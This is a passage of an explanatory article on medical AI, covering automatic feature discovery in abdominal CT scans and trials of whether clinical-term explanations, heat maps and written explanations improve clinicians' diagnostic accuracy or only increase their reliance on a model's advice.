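The studies of colorectal cancer and Alzheimer's disease each followed one striking feature, whereas Glyph, a system from Stanford, searches for many at once. Holland and colleagues applied it to 41,628 patients who had undergone abdominal CT. Three frozen models produced separate embeddings of the scans, the radiologists' reports and the patients' blood tests from the preceding year. Sparse autoencoders then separated the embeddings into 4,285 features, of which 343 came from the scans.

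The researchers ran 604,185 tests, checking every feature against each of 141 diseases that doctors first recorded one to four years after the scan. At the usual 5% threshold, about 30,000 of these tests would be positive by chance, so the researchers required a result that chance would produce less than once in 12 million tests. They found 397 features associated with a higher risk of at least one later disease, and 4,463 such associations in total.

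They then looked for the same associations in patients who had played no part in the search, using a less strict threshold.

| New patients | Number | Associations tested | Share that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Stanford hospital | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The community hospital's higher figure probably reflects its larger number of patients, which makes a weak association easier to detect. The researchers left out blood tests at the Mayo Clinic because too few patients had them. These are good results for an automatic search, but every hospital used the same trained autoencoders, so the results don't show whether the 397 features would reappear in a new training run. Holland and colleagues have released those autoencoders, so other researchers can at least measure the same features.

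Many of the associations probably reflect general illness. Fluid in the abdomen, for instance, predicted 68 diseases, but it often results from advanced liver disease or cancer. After adjustment for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and up to ten other features, only 27% of the associations remained, including 14 of the 68 for fluid in the abdomen. Some patients had several scans, but the analysis treated every scan as independent, which makes the original results look more certain than they are.

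The remaining features seem to add something to published knowledge. For 21 diseases, the team gathered 411 markers from the medical literature and used them to predict who would become ill. Adding ten of Glyph's features per disease raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.774. AUROC rose more for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (from 0.673 to 0.706), and did not rise for dementia.

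### Features missing from the reports

Glyph names its features automatically, using a method evaluated in the paper's appendix. For each of the 397 features, a language model receives data from 20 patients in whom the feature is strongly active and 20 in whom it is inactive or nearly inactive, and writes one sentence about what distinguishes the two groups. The model then receives that sentence and 40 new patients in random order, half from each group, and sorts them into the two groups. Holland and colleagues accept the name if at least 30 of the 40 answers are right, which guessing would achieve about once in a thousand attempts.

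The language model's names passed for 88.6% of the features from reports, which already consist of words. For features from scans, the model read the accompanying reports instead of the scans themselves, and only 52.5% of its names passed. Holland and colleagues infer that nearly half of these imaging features show something radiologists do not consistently write down.

Naming can also fail because a feature is polysemantic, which the researchers acknowledge may be true of some of theirs. When naming fails, the scans are therefore worth checking. Radiologists checked them for feature I76, which predicted sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, and saw severely swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, a finding any radiologist would recognise. I76 lacked a name only because the reports had not mentioned the finding reliably enough for a language model to identify it.

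I87 still has no full clinical explanation. This imaging feature predicted 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other, with at least one in every disease group the researchers studied. Of those 96 associations, 91 recurred in the new Stanford patients, 93 at the community hospital and 73 at the Mayo Clinic. After adjustment, 52 remained. I87 is more active in patients who have had their gallbladder removed and, to a lesser extent, in those with a scarred liver, but neither condition explains it fully. When the researchers divided patients by these and other conditions, I87 still predicted heart attacks in several of the subgroups.

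To locate feature I87, Holland and colleagues masked small cubes in 15 scans and measured how much the feature's activity fell. It fell most around the liver, the spleen, the first part of the small intestine and the veins that carry blood to the liver. Like a heat map, this shows only where to look. They call I87 an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning something unexplained around the liver and bile ducts, and say it may be a previously unrecognised sign.

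A feature that predicts two-thirds of the diseases on a list might simply mark people who visit hospital often, because more visits give doctors more chances to record a diagnosis. Or it might reflect disease that was already present but not yet in the records. The automatic adjustment cannot rule out either explanation, because it covers only what the researchers measured and excludes any finding that correlates too closely with the feature under test.

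I87 is a well-supported predictive feature in people who need an abdominal CT, but it isn't yet a clinical sign. Radiologists could start with the test that Wulczyn and colleagues gave their annotators. They would study scans labelled as having or lacking the feature, then try to sort new ones. If they could, that would show that people can learn to see I87, even if nobody could yet say what it is.

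## Do explanations in clinical terms improve clinicians' decisions?

Explaining a model's diagnosis in clinical terms helps patients only if it leads clinicians to better decisions. Researchers test this by asking clinicians to diagnose stored cases with and without a model's help, and by varying what the model shows besides its diagnosis. Whether an explanation appears to help depends a good deal on what they measure.

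### Trust can rise while accuracy falls

Most of these experiments measure accuracy, the share of cases a clinician gets right. Many also ask clinicians to rate their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the model's, and some record how long each case takes. Another outcome is whether clinicians can tell correct advice from wrong advice. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

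Suppose a model classifies 100 moles as melanoma or harmless and is right about 80 of them. A dermatologist reviews all 100 twice, first with only the model's diagnosis for each mole and then with an explanation as well.

| | Diagnosis only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 78 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
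| Moles diagnosed correctly | 82 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

There are only two possible diagnoses, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. The dermatologist agrees with the model much more often with the explanation, and would probably report more trust in it, but gets six more moles wrong. In general:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

Here p is the share of cases in which the model is right, a is the share of correct advice the clinician accepts, and f is the share of wrong advice the clinician follows. With p at 0.8, a rise of one percentage point in a offsets a rise of four points in f. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy just by persuading clinicians to agree with the model more often. A clinician who is right 65% of the time alone could understand none of this model's reasons and still reach 80% by always agreeing with it.

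*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the opposite case, in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice creates unwarranted trust in the model, the "white box paradox". Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. They gave the highest ratings to a box drawn around the abnormality combined with a written report. Yet across the types of explanation tested, half the physicians trusted false diagnoses. All of those diagnoses came with an explanation, so the figure doesn't show whether the physicians would have been more sceptical without one.

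### Melanoma signs in dermatologists' terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of explanations that name clinical signs. Fourteen dermatologists first labelled 3,611 dermoscopic images with signs from an agreed list, such as "thick reticular or branched lines" for melanoma and "only one pattern and only one colour" for a harmless mole. The researchers then trained a model to detect these signs and to diagnose melanoma if it found at least two melanoma signs. The model works much like a concept bottleneck model, so the signs shown on screen determine the diagnosis. The screen also outlines where the model detected each sign.

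The study had 116 participants and three phases. The clinicians diagnosed moles first without the model, then with its diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and the signs. The last two rows of the table combine the average ratings for images on which the model was certain with those for images on which it was uncertain.

| | Alone | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and signs |
|---|---|---|---|
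| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The diagnosis alone improved accuracy by about six points. The signs added another 0.9 points, a difference chance could easily produce. With the signs, 52 clinicians did better and 34 did worse.

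Confidence and trust both rose significantly. Chanda and colleagues report increases of 12% and 18%, but the average ratings rose by only about 3.5% each. The researchers probably calculated a percentage change for each image and averaged the results. By that method, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as −50%, so ratings that fluctuate with no overall rise still produce an average increase.

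The agreement figures are the most worrying result. If the model was right on about 81% of the images, as it was in an earlier test, they imply that clinicians accepted its correct advice about 2 percentage points more often and its wrong advice about 5 points more often. The increase for wrong advice could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), but nothing here suggests that naming the findings made errors easier to catch.

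Perhaps the model's signs differed from the clinicians'. Chanda and colleagues measured the overlap between the signs a clinician chose alone and the model's by doubling the number of shared signs and dividing by the total on both lists. If a clinician lists two signs, the model lists three and they share one, the overlap is 0.4. The average was 0.27 between a clinician and the model, and 0.28 between two clinicians. They call this strong alignment, but it also means that any two lists for the same mole, whether from clinicians or the model, usually contained mostly different signs. When the clinician and the model gave the same diagnosis, a larger overlap was associated with slightly more trust, though the correlation was only 0.09.

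The effect of showing the signs depended partly on experience. Clinicians who used dermoscopy regularly and took part in scientific discussion of it gained the most from the signs. Those who rarely used it did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when the signs were shown. A novice who reads "pseudopods at the lesion margin" may not be able to check whether they are there.

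### The eye-tracking study

A second experiment had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed 76 dermatologists 16 moles each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists saw each image first with the model's diagnosis, then again with the signs added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

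With 16 images, each counts for 6.25 points, so the average gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Part of that gain could also come from a second look at the same moles, because the dermatologists always saw the signs second. A comparison group that saw the plain diagnosis twice would have settled this, but the study had none. The researchers consider this explanation unlikely, because studies in radiology suggest that doctors remember few of the images they have read.

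They suggest several reasons why the signs helped here and not in 2024. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% compared with 81%. The screen also showed only the sign the model predicted with the highest confidence, whereas the earlier version listed every predicted sign, including doubtful ones.

The researchers had also changed how the model worked. To train it on images without labelled signs, they gave it one output for the diagnosis and another for the signs. The model no longer derives the diagnosis from the signs, so the sign on the screen may have played no part in it. The clearer benefit therefore came from the design whose explanations are less certain to show how the model reached its diagnosis. These explanations can still help because a correct sign draws attention to something real on the mole,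 which a dermatologist can use whether or not the model did.

The eye movements give a rough measure of effort. When dermatologists agreed with the model, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points if they saw only the diagnosis and 16.7 if they also saw the signs. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. They evidently examined a case harder when the model contradicted them. The increase with the signs could reflect closer checking or more material on the screen. Dermatologists' years of experience had no relation to how much the signs helped.

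### Heat maps and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) was designed to test a model with a systematic fault, unlike either melanoma study. The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of sudden respiratory failure, with test results and a chest X-ray, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician saw some cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also received explanations.

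| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without a model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A useful effect is therefore possible, but even a reduction of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

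Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the explanations were heat maps. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted areas that reflected low bone density. To spot the bias from the heat map, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, remember that bone density is unrelated to pneumonia, and conclude that the model was responding to age. Few seem to have done so. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating.

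An explanation that named the feature would remove the first of those steps. A doctor who read "pneumonia likely: low bone density" would probably reject the advice, and nothing in this trial suggests otherwise. But a real system might never display those words. If its list of signs covered only lung and heart diseases, it would not include low bone density, and the model could attribute the effect of age to a listed sign, such as a faint white patch in the lung. That explanation would be as wrong as the heat map but more convincing. The trial is therefore direct evidence about explanations that show a location, and its only relevance to named signs is as a warning about lists that omit the model's shortcut.

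Other experiments with heat maps had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes one where 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well, but the last increase was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Much of the enthusiasm for explanations therefore rests on weak evidence. In a study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan, six radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations alone, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the radiologists often followed the model when it was wrong.

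### Correct advice that clinicians reject

Rejecting a model's correct advice (under-reliance) can harm clinicians' performance more than following its wrong advice (over-reliance). In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 doctors and trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every case in three separate sessions, once without a model, once with its prediction, and once with its prediction and annotations on the scan. Participants were more likely to reject correct advice when they were uncertain, and this harmed their performance more than over-reliance did. The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved both performance and confidence, especially in difficult cases with bleeding.

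*The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026, and Yesil (2026) gives its main figures in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees, and the model's advice was right in 80% of cases. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, compared with no model. A reader who is right 80% of the time without the model would then be right about 88% of the time. This figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, so it overstates the effect of the annotations alone. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan, which could be due to chance.

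Part of the harm from under-reliance may arise because the model is right more often than it is wrong. With 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones, a reader who rejects 10% of the correct advice makes four errors, while one who follows 30% of the wrong advice makes three. A more accurate model gives more correct advice, so rejecting the same share of it causes more errors.

These annotations probably helped more than the heat maps because they marked bleeding, which is the finding doctors are looking for. Each mark means "there is blood here", and a radiologist can check that by looking at the scan. This is close to an explanation that names a clinical sign, whereas a heat map shows only where to look.

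*Calibrating Reliance* also reports that clinicians lose more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. In simulations, over 300 medical professionals diagnosed conditions from knee scans, heart traces and other tests, then saw the model's advice. The advice raised accuracy by only two percentage points, and clinicians relied on it appropriately much less than half the time.

### Written explanations for doctors and the public

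Language models can now put any diagnosis into clinical terms. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with older kinds in two large experiments. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026 under a different title. In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were melanomas. A classifier gave each participant ten correct diagnoses and two wrong ones. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

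| Shown with the diagnosis | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis and confidence alone, but they did so by making people follow the classifier more often in every case. If these effects stayed the same, written explanations would do worse than the diagnosis and confidence alone when the classifier was right less than about 58% of the time.

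GPT-4V, a model that accepts images and text, wrote these explanations after another model had made the diagnosis, so they could not reveal what the classifier had used. They seldom invented a sign, and more often cited one that was real but ambiguous. For example, the classifier labelled a harmless but unusual-looking mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's mismatched halves. Anyone could see the mismatch in the photograph, but it supported the wrong diagnosis. An explanation that cites a visible sign can therefore still mislead someone who doesn't know how often harmless moles show it.

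In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to type their own diagnoses for a wider range of skin diseases. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% with it. The gain was largest with the plain prediction (about 26 percentage points) and smallest with written explanations (about 18). Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but the difference could be due to chance.

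Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an accuracy of 11.5% has little room to fall, and a physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis would have been misled without becoming less accurate. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more useful. More of the students than of the physicians were right only when the classifier was right, which suggests that experience helps people resist bad advice.

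Written explanations made physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.08 without the model and 0.49 with written explanations. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

When participants saw the model's diagnosis also mattered. Half gave their own diagnosis first, and half saw the model's first. Final accuracy was about the same, but with written explanations, the share of physicians who were right only when the model was right was 19 percentage points higher among those who saw its advice first. The researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before the model shows its own.

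A flawed explanation may do harm even when an attentive doctor could refute it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes an experiment in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its answers. In one of six written cases, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that interrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test result that was not in the case. Physicians who could consult flawed advice in three of the six cases averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate. Because every physician had taken the course, the experiment could not measure how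 much worse the result would have been without it.

### What clinicians ask for

The explanations in these experiments mostly reflected researchers' ideas of what a clinician needs. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in how a system works technically than in what to do with its output: whether it applied to the patient in front of them, and how it fitted into their existing work. The AI experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians also learned about a system by trying it out, and largely relied on their institutions to judge whether it could be trusted. They reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with a system's errors.

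Sixteen interviews from one country can't show how common these views are, but they suggest why a list of signs might be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Unlike an unnamed sparse feature, a sign such as an atypical pigment network shows a dermatologist where to look and can go into the letter that justifies a biopsy.

Clinicians also want different amounts of detail at different times. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a small study of professionals who treat heart disease, participants preferred a simple bar chart showing how much each measurement contributed to a prediction. They found counterfactual ("what-if") explanations valuable but too slow for routine use, and wanted them available on request when a prediction was doubtful or the stakes were high.

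Patients may prefer different explanations from clinicians. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. Explanations of a diagnostic model often cannot give causes and mechanisms. For instance, they can show that direct contact between a tumour and fat raised the risk score, but not why such contact is dangerous. A language model will readily write a mechanism if asked, but that mechanism may satisfy both groups without being true of the disease or of the model.

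### Explanation or validation first?

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of individual cases offer false reassurance, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. A clinician at the bedside cannot check whether an explanation is faithful. If it looks sensible, the clinician fills in the missing reasoning and feels reassured, although the model may have relied on something else. Validation means testing a model on patients not used in its training, first from the same hospital and then from others. It avoids this problem because it measures how often the model is right, whatever its reasons. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they work, even though their mechanism is poorly understood.

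Chanda and colleagues agree that validation matters but reply that clinicians can't justifiably trust a model without explanations they can interpret. They accept the objection to heat maps but argue that named and outlined signs avoid it. Such signs are worth having because a validated model that is right 80% of the time is still wrong about one patient in five, and validation can't identify which one. A dermatologist who reads "black dots in the periphery" and sees only a hair has a specific reason to doubt the model's diagnosis.

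This works only if the model's diagnosis depends on the sign, the clinician can judge the sign better than the model does, and the error is visible in the signs. The last condition fails when the sign is real but the diagnosis is wrong, as with the mole whose halves did not match, or when the model used a shortcut that is not on its list of signs.

So far the trials support prioritising validation over explanation, because the accuracy of the advice affected clinicians' accuracy much more than the explanation did. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, clinicians were about 14 percentage points less accurate with the biased model than with the standard one, while heat maps changed accuracy by about two points with either model. Comparing the biased model's errors in patients under and over 80 would have revealed the fault before any clinician saw its advice. Little evidence supports regulators'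 expectation, found in some American guidance, that explanations will reveal such faults at the bedside.

The reply has some support, because annotations on brain scans and single signs on moles both improved diagnosis. But these gains came at least partly from accepting correct advice more often. No study has yet shown that named signs help experts reject wrong advice. In the only study that reported how often dermatologists agreed with wrong diagnoses, agreement, if anything, increased. The dermatologists also could not correct a sign and see the diagnosis change, as a concept bottleneck allows, so the experiments did not test what may be the best use of a named sign.

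A better experiment would give one group the model's diagnosis alone, a second group the diagnosis and the signs that determined it, and a third group the diagnosis and signs that are visible on the mole but the model did not use. All three groups would diagnose each mole before seeing any advice, and the set of moles would include many more model errors than the two or three each participant usually sees. If the second group rejected no more wrong diagnoses than the third, the signs would only be making the diagnoses more persuasive, and whether the model had used them would make no difference to the dermatologists' decisions.
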